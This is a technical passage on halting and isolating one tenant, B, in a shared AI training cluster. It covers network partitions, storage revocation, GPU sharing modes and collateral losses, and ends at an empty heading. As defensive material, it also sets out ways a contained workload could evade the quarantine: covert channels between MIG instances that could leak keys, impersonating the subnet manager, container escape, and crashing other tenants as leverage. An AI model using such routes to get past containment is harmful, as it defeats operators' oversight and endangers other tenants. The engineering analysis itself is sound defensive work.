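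Oracle makes its customers limited members, but other operators' fabrics may be set differently. If the subnet manager can't find its partition file, it makes every adapter a full member, according to NVIDIA's manual. Restarting the subnet manager with the file missing could undo the quarantine. NVIDIA's *UFM-SDN App CLI Guide* lists full membership as the default on one of the company's management appliances and says an operator can't change this setting while UFM or the subnet manager is running.

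An operator that discovers this in an emergency would have to interrupt fabric management for every tenant or find another way to cut B off. Disabling B's switch ports is probably better, and it also blocks management packets, which P_Keys don't restrict.

#### Keys that protect the fabric's management

B has administrator rights on its servers, so its software could try to impersonate the subnet manager and restore its own membership. InfiniBand has several other keys to prevent this kind of attack. They work like passwords and don't encrypt anything.

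The management key (M_Key) prevents anyone who doesn't have it from changing a port's settings. The SM_Key prevents an unknown subnet manager from taking over from the real one. The SA_Key protects sensitive requests to the service that keeps records about the fabric. Oracle sets a different management key on every device and changes the keys daily. It also blocks customers' servers from sending subnet-management packets, using a firewall in the adapter that the customer can't turn off.

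The management key's protection can lapse. NVIDIA explains that when a device receives a wrong key, it reports this to the subnet manager and waits for a set period. If the subnet manager doesn't respond, the device stops requiring the key. This lets an operator recover from a failed subnet manager, but an attacker could exploit the same failure. Setting the period to zero makes the protection permanent.

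B might also try to use another tenant's identity. Oracle found that a customer with administrator rights could change an adapter's GUID, which operators had to rely on to decide membership. If B copied a GUID from one of C's adapters, the subnet manager would at best detect the duplicate and disable both, so C would lose its connection as well. Oracle avoids this by giving the subnet manager a file that lists the GUID expected at every switch port, so it can disable only the port with the wrong one.

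On an Ethernet backend fabric, the operator would separate tenants much as it does on the frontend. In Oracle's Ethernet clusters, each server must also authenticate before it can use the backend. The control plane then configures the switch port for the customer's cluster, so the operator can withdraw access from a single place.

### What the training job does

Suppose B is training a model on its 256 ordinary GPUs when the operator removes B's P_Key. The GPUs exchange results through collective operations, which need data from every GPU in the group, so the job stalls almost immediately.

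The tenant's programs keep running for a while after the connections are cut. Most training jobs on NVIDIA hardware exchange data through NCCL, the company's communication library. By default, recent versions set the network adapter to wait about 4.3 seconds for an acknowledgement and retry up to seven times. Eight attempts take about 34 seconds, but the InfiniBand standard lets an adapter wait up to four times as long, so a sender should report an error within about two and a quarter minutes.

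A GPU that is only waiting to receive data may get no error, because it isn't notified when the sender loses its connection. The training framework sets a separate time limit for this. In PyTorch, the most common framework, a collective operation through NCCL times out after 10 minutes by default (30 in earlier versions), and PyTorch then aborts the operation and crashes the program. B can set a much longer limit, so the operator shouldn't count on the job ending after 10 minutes.

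The GPUs may appear fully busy while they wait, because NCCL keeps a small program running on them to check for incoming data. Their power consumption usually falls, so a drop in power is a better sign that useful work has stopped.

When the program crashes, it releases the GPU memory that held the model, so an operator that cuts the backend to preserve evidence may lose some of that evidence within a minute. The operator would have to pause the machines or copy their memory first.

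The cut also leaves B with a lot of computing power. The eight GPUs inside each server can still exchange data over NVLink, as can the 36 in B's half of the rack. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, and a common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so B could train a model of somewhat less than 40 billion parameters on each server. It could also keep running much larger trained models, which need less memory per parameter.

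If the frontend is still open, B could even restart the original job over it. The job would probably run much more slowly, because the frontend may have only one-sixteenth of the backend's capacity.

### Shared storage

B's machines reach storage over a network route, but anyone with a valid key may be able to reach some of the same data from elsewhere. The operator has to block both kinds of access without deleting the data.

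Netris describes two common ways to provide the route to storage. In the first, the operator puts the storage system in a separate virtual network and exchanges selected routes with each tenant's network. The operator can then withdraw B's routes without affecting the other tenants. In the second, the storage system has a separate virtual interface in each tenant's network, and the operator disables the one in B's. Some clusters also connect storage to an InfiniBand fabric, and changes to the frontend network don't affect that connection.

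A server mounts a file storage volume so that its programs can use it like a local drive. The storage system has a list of the machines or users allowed to mount the volume. Removing B from the list prevents new mounts, but the operator needs to check that the system also rejects requests from servers that have already mounted it. In Lustre, a file system common on large clusters, the operator can evict a connected machine. The machine normally reconnects by itself, so the operator should block it first.

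B's programs reach object storage through web requests signed with a key. The operator should disable B's keys and add a rule that denies all access to B's data. The rule also blocks keys the operator missed and links B has already shared. On Amazon's S3 storage service, such a link can last up to seven days.

The storage system may be set to move or delete B's data automatically. For example, B could have configured it to copy every new checkpoint to another account, or to delete checkpoints after a week. These tasks don't pass through B's machines, so the operator has to suspend them separately. The operator should also keep any encryption keys, because deleting the only key to an encrypted volume makes its data permanently unreadable.

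The operator should deny B both read and write access to its data. Read-only access would preserve the data but still let B copy its checkpoints. The operator should then take a snapshot, a read-only record of a volume at one moment, so that the data is protected if somebody later restores B's access by mistake.

B can lose some work even if the operator cuts its connections carefully. If the operator blocks storage while B is saving a checkpoint, that checkpoint will be incomplete, and B will have to return to the previous one. With hourly checkpoints, B could have to repeat up to an hour of work on 256 GPUs, or 256 GPU-hours. An ordinary shutdown may also hang while the operating system waits to finish writing its files, so the operator will probably have to force some machines off.

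### When only some of the cuts take effect

Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink have separate controllers, so even if an operator issues every command at once, B will probably stay connected to some networks for a short time after it is cut off from others. If a command fails, the partial connection could last for hours.

| What the operator has cut | What B may still be able to do |
|---|---|
| Backend fabric only | Send data to the internet, receive instructions and move its training job to the frontend |
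| Internet access only | Continue training, save checkpoints and exchange data with other machines in the cluster |
| Frontend network, including storage | Continue training on data it has already loaded and send data over the backend |
| Both networks on 31 of B's 32 servers | Use the remaining server, with eight GPUs, to download checkpoints and send them out |
| Every server, but not the storage keys | Download checkpoints from a computer elsewhere |

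Status reports can miss an incomplete disconnection. NVIDIA warns that the combined status for all the fabrics in its bare-metal software doesn't cover changes to security groups, so a server could appear synchronised while its DPU was still applying old filter rules. The operator has to check a separate list of machines that have not yet received the new rules.

The control software may also undo a correct change. It regularly compares each fabric with its own database and corrects any difference. If an engineer removes B's adapters directly in UFM but the database still lists them as members, the software may treat the removal as an error and put them back. These checks protect against accidental changes, and Oracle and Netris describe similar ones. To make the cut last, the operator has to change the database or suspend the automatic corrections for B.

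When a customer gives up a server, NVIDIA's software reports it as deleted only after every fabric confirms the server's removal. A quarantine should wait for the same confirmations, but the operator can't use the deletion command, because deletion also prepares the server for its next customer.

### A safe order for the example cluster

Some preparation has to happen before any emergency. The operator should make every tenant a limited member of the default InfiniBand partition, confirm that its DPUs are in the right mode and test its access to the BMCs. During the quarantine, once it has blocked new machines and revoked B's credentials, it could cut the connections in this order:

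1. Save B's network settings, storage permissions and list of adapters.
2. Block B's internet traffic at the edge of the site.
3. Disable B's storage keys, deny access to its data and suspend automatic copying and deletion.
4. Move the frontend connections of B's 32 servers and nine rack trays to a quarantine network, and block the virtual machine's own port on the server it shares with C.
5. Remove B's adapters from its InfiniBand partition.
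6. Confirm each change with the controller responsible for it, and switch off any whole server or tray that the operator can't isolate.

The operator should cut the internet connection first because it can't retrieve data that has left the site. A block at the edge may also need only a few changes, while the quarantine network needs one for each of 41 machines. The operator should cut the backend last because this crashes the training job, and doing it earlier could alert B's staff while they can still respond. If B is attacking other tenants over the backend, however, the operator should cut the backend first.

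The steps for B's virtual machine and MIG instances have to be narrower, since the servers' own connections also carry other tenants' traffic.

#### When to reverse a change

Suppose the first four steps succeed but UFM rejects the command to remove B's adapters. In ordinary network maintenance, an engineer might reverse the earlier steps to return the tenant to a known working state. Netris warns that this is difficult, because the engineer must coordinate it across every fabric and a mismatch can expose traffic. In a quarantine, reversing the steps would also reconnect a possibly hostile tenant to the internet.

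It is better to leave every successful cut in place and, if a cut fails, to stop the machines. The operator should reverse a change only if it has harmed another tenant or someone with authority has decided to release B. If a change has harmed another tenant, the operator should reverse only that change and find a narrower way to make it.

Some switches can automatically restore their previous settings if an engineer doesn't confirm a change within a few minutes. This rollback is worth using on shared switches because it protects engineers who accidentally cut off their own access, but it could also reconnect B. If the internet block is on a different device, B will at least stay cut off from the outside when a switch rolls back.

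To release B, the operator should restore its backend and storage connections before its internet connection. The operator can then check that B's machines are back in the right partition and can reach only their own data before they can communicate with anyone outside.

#### Keeping the management path open

The operator still needs to reach B's hardware after cutting B's network and storage connections. It uses the management network to send new settings to the DPUs, confirm that the DPUs have applied them and switch servers off through their BMCs. NVIDIA's *Network Connectivity Issues* lists the connections to the control software, the password store and the BMCs among those an operator should check when its procedures stall. If the quarantine cuts these connections too, the operator may have no remote way to stop B's servers.

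Shutting down an entire frontend switch could also cut off any management traffic that passes through it. Netris recommends a small separate network for the software that controls the switches, so that an error in the main network can't disconnect the controller needed to repair it.

Netris notes that operators often connect each tenant's network to a management network so that servers can reach the software that installs and maintains them. If that connection stays open, B's machines can still reach a system with access to other tenants' servers. The operator should block B's machines from using the connection and manage them through their BMCs, which don't depend on B's operating system or network.

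## Tenants who share a server, a rack or one accelerator

Tenant B has 32 whole servers to itself, but its virtual machine, half rack and two MIG instances share hardware with other customers. To quarantine them, the operator needs a way to stop only B's part and must know how far a fault or a reset would spread.

### Four ways to share one GPU

In CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, a running program has a context, which holds its memory addresses and queued work. How far a failure spreads depends largely on whether customers have separate contexts.

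With time-slicing, each program has its own context and the GPU runs the programs in turn. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* that when a program makes a fatal error, such as using a memory address outside its allocation, the driver shuts down the group of command queues in which the error occurred. Time-sliced programs have separate groups, so the others keep running. The operator can also end one program without ending the rest.

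Time-slicing doesn't divide the GPU's memory, so one program can use so much that the others run out.

#### Multi-Process Service

Multi-Process Service (MPS) is NVIDIA software that lets several programs use a GPU at once. It sends all their work through one shared context, although each program keeps its own memory addresses. Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service* recommends MPS for cooperating workloads, but workloads from different cloud customers usually don't cooperate.

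Liu and colleagues found 14 kinds of fault that a program could trigger on the GPUs they tested, which included the A100 and H100. Under MPS, 12 of the 14 ended every program on the GPU. One reason is that a computing unit's error report doesn't identify the program responsible, so the driver destroys the queues that all the programs share. The other two faults didn't end every program because they occurred while copying data, and each program has its own queues for that.

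The damage can also reach other GPUs. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* gives an example in which one program uses GPUs 0 and 1. If a different program causes a fatal fault on GPU 0, every program on both GPUs has to exit, and MPS accepts no new programs on those GPUs until all of them have exited. A hostile program that did not exit could therefore keep the others from restarting until the operator killed it.

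If a program running under MPS still has work on the GPU, killing it with an ordinary signal can make other programs hang or corrupt their data, and the operator then has to restart MPS and everything using it. NVIDIA provides a separate command that safely ends the program's GPU work, after which the operator can kill the program itself. If the program is in a container, the operator has to give the command the program's process number on the host, not the one inside the container.

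A program that crashes with GPU work outstanding can do the same damage as one the operator kills carelessly. Cutting off B's storage might cause such a crash, so an operator using MPS should run the termination command first.

Operators may also struggle to see which customer is busy, because monitoring tools attribute all the programs' activity to the MPS server. By default, the server accepts programs from only one user account. NVIDIA offers a mode that accepts several, but that mode removes the isolation between accounts.

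Newer software reduces the problem. Liu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's r610 driver can contain some faults if the operator gives each program a fixed set of computing units, though programs then can't borrow idle units from each other. They also built a modified driver that contained all the memory faults a program could trigger. In an earlier study covering 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, memory faults of this kind made up 94 percent of the faults reported. For faults in the computing units, their system switches each program to a standby copy. In one test, a language model stopped producing text for 355 milliseconds. Their system is a research prototype, so operators can't assume it will behave the same way on their own clusters.

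#### Virtual GPUs

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software gives each virtual machine what appears to be its own GPU. Usually, each machine has a fixed share of the memory and takes turns on the computing units. The operator can also base virtual GPUs on MIG instances.

Virtual GPUs help with quarantine because the controls are outside the customer's virtual machine. The operator can stop one virtual machine through the hypervisor while the others keep their virtual GPUs. A fatal error should also affect only the virtual machine where it occurs, since the machines don't share a context.

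Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) note in *PAGE404* that NVIDIA doesn't support virtual GPUs on servers with Arm processors, including its Grace Hopper machines. Customers sharing a GPU on these servers use containers and one common driver.

#### Multi-Instance GPU

MIG divides the chip itself. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (Zambianco, Fasol and Doriguzzi-Corin, 2025) describes how this works on an 80-gigabyte A100, which has seven slices of computing units and eight 10-gigabyte slices of memory. The smallest instance has one slice of each. Larger instances come in a few fixed sizes and must occupy particular positions on the chip.

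A fatal error in one MIG instance doesn't end programs in another. Instances also have little effect on each other's speed. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) divided an A100 into two equal instances, ran an image classifier in one and gradually increased the load in the other. They concluded that MIG provides a high level of isolation.

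Published accounts differ on whether an operator can resize instances while customers are using the GPU. Kim, Yeom and Kim (2025) write in *Flex-MIG* that operators using Kubernetes typically have to clear all work from the GPU first. On their A100 system, the change itself took 100 to 120 seconds. Zambianco and colleagues assume that software can create instances as customers arrive, and cite a scheduler that does so. The two accounts are compatible if the obstacle is NVIDIA's management software for Kubernetes. Kim and colleagues call the requirement operational rather than a limit of the hardware.

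A quarantine doesn't require resizing. The operator can end B's programs and leave B's instances empty.

#### What separates the customers

*Topology-Aware Virtualization over Inter-Core Connected Neural Processing Units* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the software responsible for isolation under each method. The scheduler is responsible on time-sliced GPUs, the MPS server under MPS, and the hypervisor under MIG. When customers use MIG through containers, the host's operating system and driver are responsible instead of the hypervisor.

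| Method | What customers share | What separates them | Effect of one program's fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Computing units in turn, memory, driver | Scheduler and driver | Usually ends only that program |
| MPS | Computing units at the same time, memory, context | MPS server | Usually ends every program on the GPU, and sometimes on others |
| Virtual GPU, time-sliced | Computing units in turn | Scheduler and hypervisor | Should affect only that virtual machine |
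| MIG | The chip's power and firmware, often the driver | GPU hardware, configured by the operator's software | Affects only that instance |

A full GPU reset restarts the chip and clears its memory. This stops every customer under all four methods, so the operator should use a reset in a quarantine only as a last resort. Overheating and some hardware errors can make a reset unavoidable.

### GPUs in one server

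In an eight-GPU server, NVSwitch chips let each GPU exchange data with any other over NVLink. If the operator rents the GPUs to several customers, NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software programs the switches to block NVLink traffic between different customers' GPUs. The operator runs Fabric Manager outside the customers' virtual machines.

The operator has to choose from a fixed list of GPU partitions. Yin and Wang found 15 on a server with B300 GPUs: one with all eight GPUs, two with four, four with two, and eight with one. Many overlap, so the operator can't use them all at once. A customer that wants three GPUs with NVLink has to take a partition of four.

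Turning a partition on or off took 10 to 20 seconds per customer. Yin and Wang ran two virtual machines at the same time, with two GPUs each, and each machine could see only its own pair. In an earlier test, they started two machines with four GPUs each, which is how B and C divide their shared server, but a software problem kept those machines from running GPU programs. The tests didn't measure whether one customer's job kept running while the operator stopped the other's, so an operator would have to test that.

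In a modern server, an operator can reset each of B's GPUs separately. According to the manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool, this has been possible since the A100 generation, although A100 servers need Fabric Manager to be running. On older servers, resetting one GPU requires resetting every GPU connected to it by NVLink.

Fabric Manager can cause problems of its own. Yin and Wang found that outdated partition records caused errors inside customers' machines, and a related bug kept them from completing their eight-GPU tests. According to NVIDIA's driver release notes, *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*, Fabric Manager now aborts if it detects a crash in NVLSM, another program that manages the switches. The operator should find out whether C's job would survive such an abort.

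B's partition can stay in place after B's virtual machine stops, because B's GPUs are then idle. Leaving it avoids an unnecessary change to switches that C is using.

### A rack of 72 GPUs

An NVL72 rack has 18 trays of GPUs and nine trays of NVLink switches. Every GPU connects to every switch chip, so no switch belongs only to B or D.

The operator uses control software on a switch tray to divide the GPUs into partitions. B's administrator rights on its own nine trays shouldn't let it change these partitions. B and D are already in separate partitions, so the operator can quarantine B without changing either partition. It can switch off B's trays and leave the switches running.

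If a GPU or tray in B's half fails, B's whole job may crash, because B's GPUs can use one another's memory over NVLink. D's job should continue, since the partition prevents it from using memory in B's trays.

A failed switch tray would affect both tenants. Each tray provides one-ninth of every GPU's NVLink capacity, so D would lose at least that much speed when exchanging data, and its job might crash. Switching off a tray is therefore a bad way to cut B's NVLink connections.

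Changing the partitions during an emergency also carries some risk. In 2026, NVIDIA fixed a bug that could leave a GPU unable to rejoin the NVLink network after a command to add it to a partition failed. The same release fixed a bug that could crash the rack's fabric manager when it failed to send management messages. An operator still running older software could break a working partition setup by changing it.

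Replacing a broken tray can also affect the records, because an operator can define a partition by its GPUs' hardware identifiers, which change with the tray. NVIDIA's *Version 595.58.03(Linux)/595.97(Windows)* describes a fix that removes the old identifiers from the default partition and adds the new ones. If one of B's trays fails while the operator is holding them, the operator should check which partition the replacement joins before switching it on.

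### AMD's and Google's hardware

AMD's MI300X GPU contains eight smaller computing chips, which the operator can present to software as one large GPU or as up to eight smaller ones. The operator can also choose whether data spreads across all the memory or stays in one of four regions. If the GPU is split into eight and data spreads across all the memory, the eight small GPUs use the same memory hardware.

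As with MIG, the operator can end one customer's programs without changing how the GPU is divided. Changing the memory setting is much more disruptive. AMD's command-line tool warns that users must first close every GPU workload. The tool then restarts the driver and applies the new setting to all connected GPUs.

A full reset can also affect more GPUs on AMD servers than on recent NVIDIA ones. When the GPUs in a bare-metal server are directly connected, AMD's Linux driver resets them all together. Newer versions of the driver first try to reset only the stuck queue, but if that fails, one customer's hung program could interrupt all eight GPUs.

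Google divides its TPUs differently. In 2023 Google's engineers described a TPU v4 supercomputer with 4,096 chips in 64 blocks of 64. Copper cables connect the chips inside each block. Optical switches with tiny movable mirrors connect the blocks, and Google sets the mirrors to join several blocks into one customer's slice.

If no mirror directs light between two slices, their chips have no path to each other over this network. The engineers compared this to an air gap. It separates the slices more strongly than a routing rule, because even a packet with the wrong label has no physical path to the other slice. But the mirrors can't separate small slices within one block, and the servers that control the TPUs still use the data centre's ordinary network. Isolating a TPU customer would therefore also require the frontend and storage cuts.

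Google can stop one slice without stopping the others. But a failed optical switch could affect many customers, because each switch carries links for all 64 blocks.

### What the operator can stop alone

| Hardware | Smallest unit the operator can stop alone | What could stop the neighbours too |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sliced GPU | One program | A GPU reset or driver restart |
| GPU using MPS | One program, with the MPS termination command | A fatal fault or a careless kill signal |
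| Virtual GPUs | One virtual machine | A GPU reset or hypervisor failure |
| GPU using MIG | The programs in one instance | A GPU reset, or resizing with some Kubernetes software |
| Server divided by Fabric Manager | One virtual machine with its GPUs | A power cut or host failure |
| NVL72 rack with bare-metal tenants | One tray of four GPUs | A failure of the NVLink switches or cooling |
| Divided AMD MI300X | The programs in one division | A memory-setting change or full reset |
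| TPU v4 | One slice | An optical switch failure |

The half rack is the easiest of B's three shared holdings to stop. B's 36 GPUs fill exactly nine trays, so the operator can send nine power-off commands without affecting D's trays. If B had rented 34 GPUs and another customer had the remaining two in the ninth tray, switching off that tray would have stopped the other customer as well.

On the server B shares with C, the operator should force off B's virtual machine and keep its four GPUs assigned to B. It should then check the power use of those four GPUs, not the server's total. If the virtual machine won't stop, the operator can kill the hypervisor process that runs it. If that also fails, the operator may have to choose between leaving B's virtual machine isolated while C saves its work and cutting the server's power immediately, depending on how dangerous B's computation is.

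For the two MIG instances, the operator should block replacements for B's programs, end the programs and leave the instances empty. If a program gets stuck inside the driver, even a forced kill won't end it, and clearing it could require restarting the server. A restart would stop the workloads in the other five instances and on the server's other GPUs.

Isolating the instances without stopping them would be harder. NVIDIA doesn't support direct NVLink or PCIe transfers between MIG instances, but Kim and colleagues ran a single job across several by passing data through the server's main memory. An operator would have to block shared memory as well as the network to keep B's two programs from communicating.

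### Leaks between customers on one chip

Even under MIG, all the customers on a chip still share some of its smaller parts. In 2023, Zhang, Allen and colleagues reported in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that MIG did not divide the last-level translation lookaside buffer, a cache of recent address translations that the GPU uses to find data in memory. On a commercial cloud service, two cooperating programs in separate instances used this buffer to communicate at up to 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8 percent accuracy. The channel still carried more than 25,000 bits per second while one instance was training a neural network.

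Nazaraliyev and colleagues found two more channels on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module. The GH200 automatically moves frequently used data from the processor's memory to the GPU's. MIG instances share the counters that track this use and the driver that moves the data. The researchers tested instances in separate containers that shared a driver. The attacking program did not need administrator rights.

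Cooperating programs could send about 8,500 bits per second through the counters, with 1.5 percent errors. They could also send about 8,100 bits per second through delays in the driver, with 4 percent errors. A program could also learn about a neighbour that wasn't cooperating. It distinguished ten GPU workloads with 94 percent accuracy and estimated how many tokens (pieces of text) a language model was processing, with an average error of 4.6. It could also infer something about a neighbour that was using only the CPU.

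NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers it didn't consider the leaks a security issue. It said the leaks were coarse and that untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't require customers to share an NVLink connection.

NVIDIA's description is reasonable if the worry is a neighbour copying a whole model. At 8,500 bits per second, sending the 16 gigabytes of an eight-billion-parameter model would take about 174 days, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds. If B had an accomplice in another instance on the same chip, isolation could stop B from sending out its model but fail to protect a storage key, which is another reason to revoke the key itself.

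AMD's GPUs have leaked data too. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed that programs on some GPUs from AMD and other makers could read data that an earlier program had left in the chip's local memory. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, about 181 megabytes leaked for each query to a seven-billion-parameter language model. AMD planned a mode that would clear this memory and stop programs from running side by side, but said administrators would have to turn it on.

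None of these leaks would let B's computation continue after a halt. They threaten confidentiality and weaken a quarantine that relies on isolation, but they need a program running on the chip. The operator closes B's end of the channel by stopping B's program, even without knowing beforehand that the channel exists.

A halt is more likely to fail if the customer being stopped, B, has taken control of the host server. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, software that gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container could have used the flaw to take over the whole server. NVIDIA released a fix. If B exploited a flaw like this, it could run programs outside its container and interfere with the tools meant to stop them. The operator couldn't rely on ending the programs in B's instances, and would probably have to move the other customers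 to different servers, then shut down and rebuild the affected one.

B could also use a crash as leverage. Under MPS, a program that detected it was about to be stopped could deliberately trigger a fault that also crashes the other programs sharing the GPU. This wouldn't save B's computation, but it would cause an outage for other customers that a clean quarantine would have avoided.

### Renting only whole servers

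An operator can avoid most of these problems by never putting two customers on the same server. B would then have no other customer on its GPUs to leak data to, and the operator could cut a server's power without stopping another customer's work. NVIDIA recommends this arrangement where possible, and large AI developers usually rent whole servers. Even in the example cluster, which exaggerates the problem, only four of B's 296 whole GPUs are in a server that it shares with another customer.

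Giving B's virtual machine its own server would leave four GPUs idle. At two dollars per GPU-hour, that costs about $190 a day, which might be worth paying to protect C's much larger job. The same policy is hard to justify for a customer that needs two-sevenths of a GPU, because a dedicated eight-GPU server would waste about $370 of computing time a day to provide about $14 of it.

A cheaper policy is to keep small customers together on servers that no large job uses. The operator would still have to stop each customer's workload individually, but resetting a GPU or restarting a server would interrupt only small jobs.

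Giving each tenant whole servers doesn't solve the problem in an NVL72 rack, because B and D would still share its NVLink switches. To separate them completely, the operator would have to rent out the rack as a single unit. The operator would still need to make the network and storage cuts.

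## What other tenants lose

Quarantining tenant B can also stop other tenants' work. If the operator switches off a server that B shares with tenant C, C's loss is easy to calculate. A mistake in software that every tenant depends on is harder to predict and can cause far greater losses.

### Switching off the shared server

When a quarantine stops another tenant's synchronous job, the collateral loss includes the work done since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to get the job running again. Both apply to every GPU in the job, including those that never lost power:

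Collateral loss = GPUs in the job × (time since the last checkpoint + time until the job restarts)

Suppose B's virtual machine won't stop, so the operator cuts the power to its server. C loses four GPUs there, which stops its 60-GPU job. If C last saved its work 30 minutes ago and needs 10 minutes to restart, it loses 60 × 40/60 = 40 GPU-hours, fewer than three of them on the four GPUs that lost power.

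| What the operator does | Time C loses | Collateral loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stops B's virtual machine through the hypervisor | None | 0 GPU-hours |
| Warns C, waits for it to save, then cuts the power | 10 minutes, plus the time to save | About 10 GPU-hours |
| Cuts the power without warning, and C restarts on a spare server | 40 minutes | 40 GPU-hours |
| Cuts the power without warning, and C waits an hour for the same server | 100 minutes | 100 GPU-hours |

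The 10-minute restart assumes the operator has a spare server ready. Without one, C could restart on its other 56 GPUs if its software allows. It would then lose only four GPU-hours for each hour the shared server stayed off.

Warning C is worthwhile unless B is doing something urgent. Five minutes' notice saves C about 30 GPU-hours and gives B's virtual machine another third of a GPU-hour. The operator has to keep B's network and storage blocked during those five minutes, and should tell C only that the server is about to go down.

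A job can lose time without crashing. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, a 2026 paper on power management, explains that slowing a single GPU slows a whole synchronous job. If the operator copied the memory of B's virtual machine for investigators and this slowed C's half of the server by 20 percent for 10 minutes, C's whole job would slow down and C would lose two GPU-hours.

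Switching off the server with B's two MIG instances would take seven whole GPUs and five-sevenths of another from other customers, almost twice as many as C loses on its server. But if those customers run separate small jobs and lose the same 40 minutes, the total is only about five GPU-hours. To estimate collateral loss, the operator needs to know which jobs extend beyond the server, which a list of its GPUs won't show.

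The operator should rarely have to cut power to a shared server, although the customer reports of stuck machines on Amazon's cloud don't show how common the problem is.

### Mistakes that reach everyone

In February 2025 a Cloudflare employee was responding to a report of a phishing site whose files were in R2, the company's storage service. The employee meant to disable that one site but disabled the gateway through which every customer reached R2. Cloudflare (2025) reports that all R2 operations failed for 59 minutes, although no stored data was lost.

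This incident resembles a quarantine that went wrong. Cloudflare's own services run in accounts much like its customers' accounts, and its abuse-handling software had no rule against disabling them. The on-call engineers took half an hour to find the cause. They couldn't reverse the action themselves because the tool for doing so depended on R2, so they had to find another team with deeper access.

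Cloudflare called this the first R2 incident of its kind and length. It handles abuse reports routinely, so the chance of such an error in any one action is presumably low. The chance would probably be higher in a quarantine, which staff carry out rarely and in a hurry.

Afterwards, Cloudflare blocked its staff from disabling services in internal accounts and began requiring a second person to approve unusual shutdowns. An AI cluster's operator could similarly keep a list of accounts, switches and storage gateways that its quarantine software is blocked from changing. The operator should also check that the command to undo each step doesn't depend on the system that step cuts off.

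Revoking credentials carries a similar risk. A month later, Cloudflare's engineers made a mistake while replacing the credentials that R2's gateway used to reach its own storage. Jones (2025), in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, reports that every write and about 35 percent of reads failed for 67 minutes. An operator revoking B's storage keys should confirm that no shared service uses them.

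#### A wrong rule on a shared network

One tenant's settings can also break equipment that serves many tenants. In October 2025, "an inadvertent tenant configuration change" disrupted Azure Front Door, a service that delivers websites and applications around the world, according to Microsoft's review as quoted by InfoQ (2025). The disruption lasted nearly nine hours and also affected Microsoft 365 and Xbox Live.

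Microsoft then temporarily blocked configuration changes while it added safeguards. It wants one tenant's bad settings to affect only that tenant, and considers about 10 minutes a practical target for restoring the last settings that worked. An operator that imposed a similar block would need to exempt quarantines, because most ways of isolating B are configuration changes.

Noticing a mistake within 10 minutes may be fast enough for a website but is too slow for a training job. If the operator wrongly disconnected C's servers from the backend fabric and took that long to notice, C's job would probably have failed already, and C would have to restart it from its last checkpoint.

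The loss depends on how many servers the wrong rule reaches. If it cut off 16 of other tenants' servers and each job on them lost the same 40 minutes, the loss would be about 85 GPU-hours, or more if any of those jobs also ran on other servers. If it cut off all the other tenants' servers, their roughly 800 GPUs would lose about 530 GPU-hours. A network change with a one-in-ten chance of doing that would lose about 53 GPU-hours on average, whereas switching off the server B shares with C would lose at most 40 if a spare is available.

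Operators can reduce this risk by changing one switch first and checking that the neighbours' traffic still flows before continuing. Netris warns that it is hard to predict whether a change to one network will preserve tenants' boundaries on the others. A rehearsed script that accepts only B's recorded ports is safer than an engineer typing port numbers in an emergency.

#### Restarting a network controller

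Restarting a controller usually does less harm than a wrong rule, because switches can keep forwarding traffic with the settings they already have. Restarts are dangerous when many devices restart together and all need new settings.

Before the Azure network failure of 30 September 2026, Microsoft had paused updates to a group of network gateways. When the pause expired, many updates resumed at once, and the restarting gateways overloaded the shared control plane with requests for their settings. Some gateways reported a healthy status before they had recovered their routes, so the update moved on to their backups, leaving both out of service.

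During a quarantine, the operator also pauses automatic restarts and corrections for B. When it lifts the pauses, weeks of delayed changes could run at once, so it should release them in small batches. If it has to restart a controller, it should restart one copy at a time and send test traffic through the network before restarting the next, since a healthy status report isn't enough.

### Interference on shared networks

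While B is running, its traffic can slow other tenants. Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* by running several training jobs side by side on six systems. The jobs exchanged real data over the networks, but timed pauses replaced the calculations.

Inside an NVL72 rack, nearly every slowdown was below 1.5 percent, and the rare exceptions reached 4 percent. D therefore probably loses almost nothing by sharing a rack with B, so stopping B would barely help D.

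Jobs spread across a large supercomputer slowed down more. On JUPITER, in Germany, most jobs whose GPUs were all under one network switch slowed by no more than 15 percent. On Leonardo, in Italy, some jobs with about 1,000 GPUs took up to 65 percent longer on average. The scheduler had scattered those jobs across more than ten groups of switches, and they competed with other users' jobs for the links between groups.

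Some results were much worse, including an eight-GPU job on JUPITER that appeared to run almost 24 times slower. Raffi and colleagues found that measurements of small jobs of this type were very unstable even without deliberate competition, so these extremes are a poor guide to how much a neighbour can slow a job.

Putting four of a job's servers under each switch cut the average slowdown from about 15 percent to 5 for 224-GPU jobs on JUPITER. Keeping each tenant's servers together would also make a quarantine safer, because fewer switches would carry both B's traffic and another tenant's.

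These measurements suggest that halting B should leave its neighbours' network speed unchanged or improve it. Isolating B could slow its neighbours' storage traffic if B lost only the backend fabric and moved its training to the frontend network, where the two would compete. The operator should therefore also block or limit B's frontend connection when it cuts off the backend.

There seems to be no published trial in which an operator stopped one large tenant's workload and recorded its neighbours' performance. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) reports the nearest measurement, which is of a job starting. In its stress test, three jobs, each using thousands of GPUs, constantly sent data. After one job started, a second lost 3 percent of its bandwidth. The second job's largest loss during the test was 5 percent.

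Stopping the first job would presumably have given that bandwidth back. But a quarantine also involves sudden disconnections, changes to shared switches and a burst of commands to the controllers, none of which happen when a job starts. The engineers ran their stress test before the cluster opened to users. In a similar test, an operator could stop one of the jobs without harming a customer.

### Storage surges

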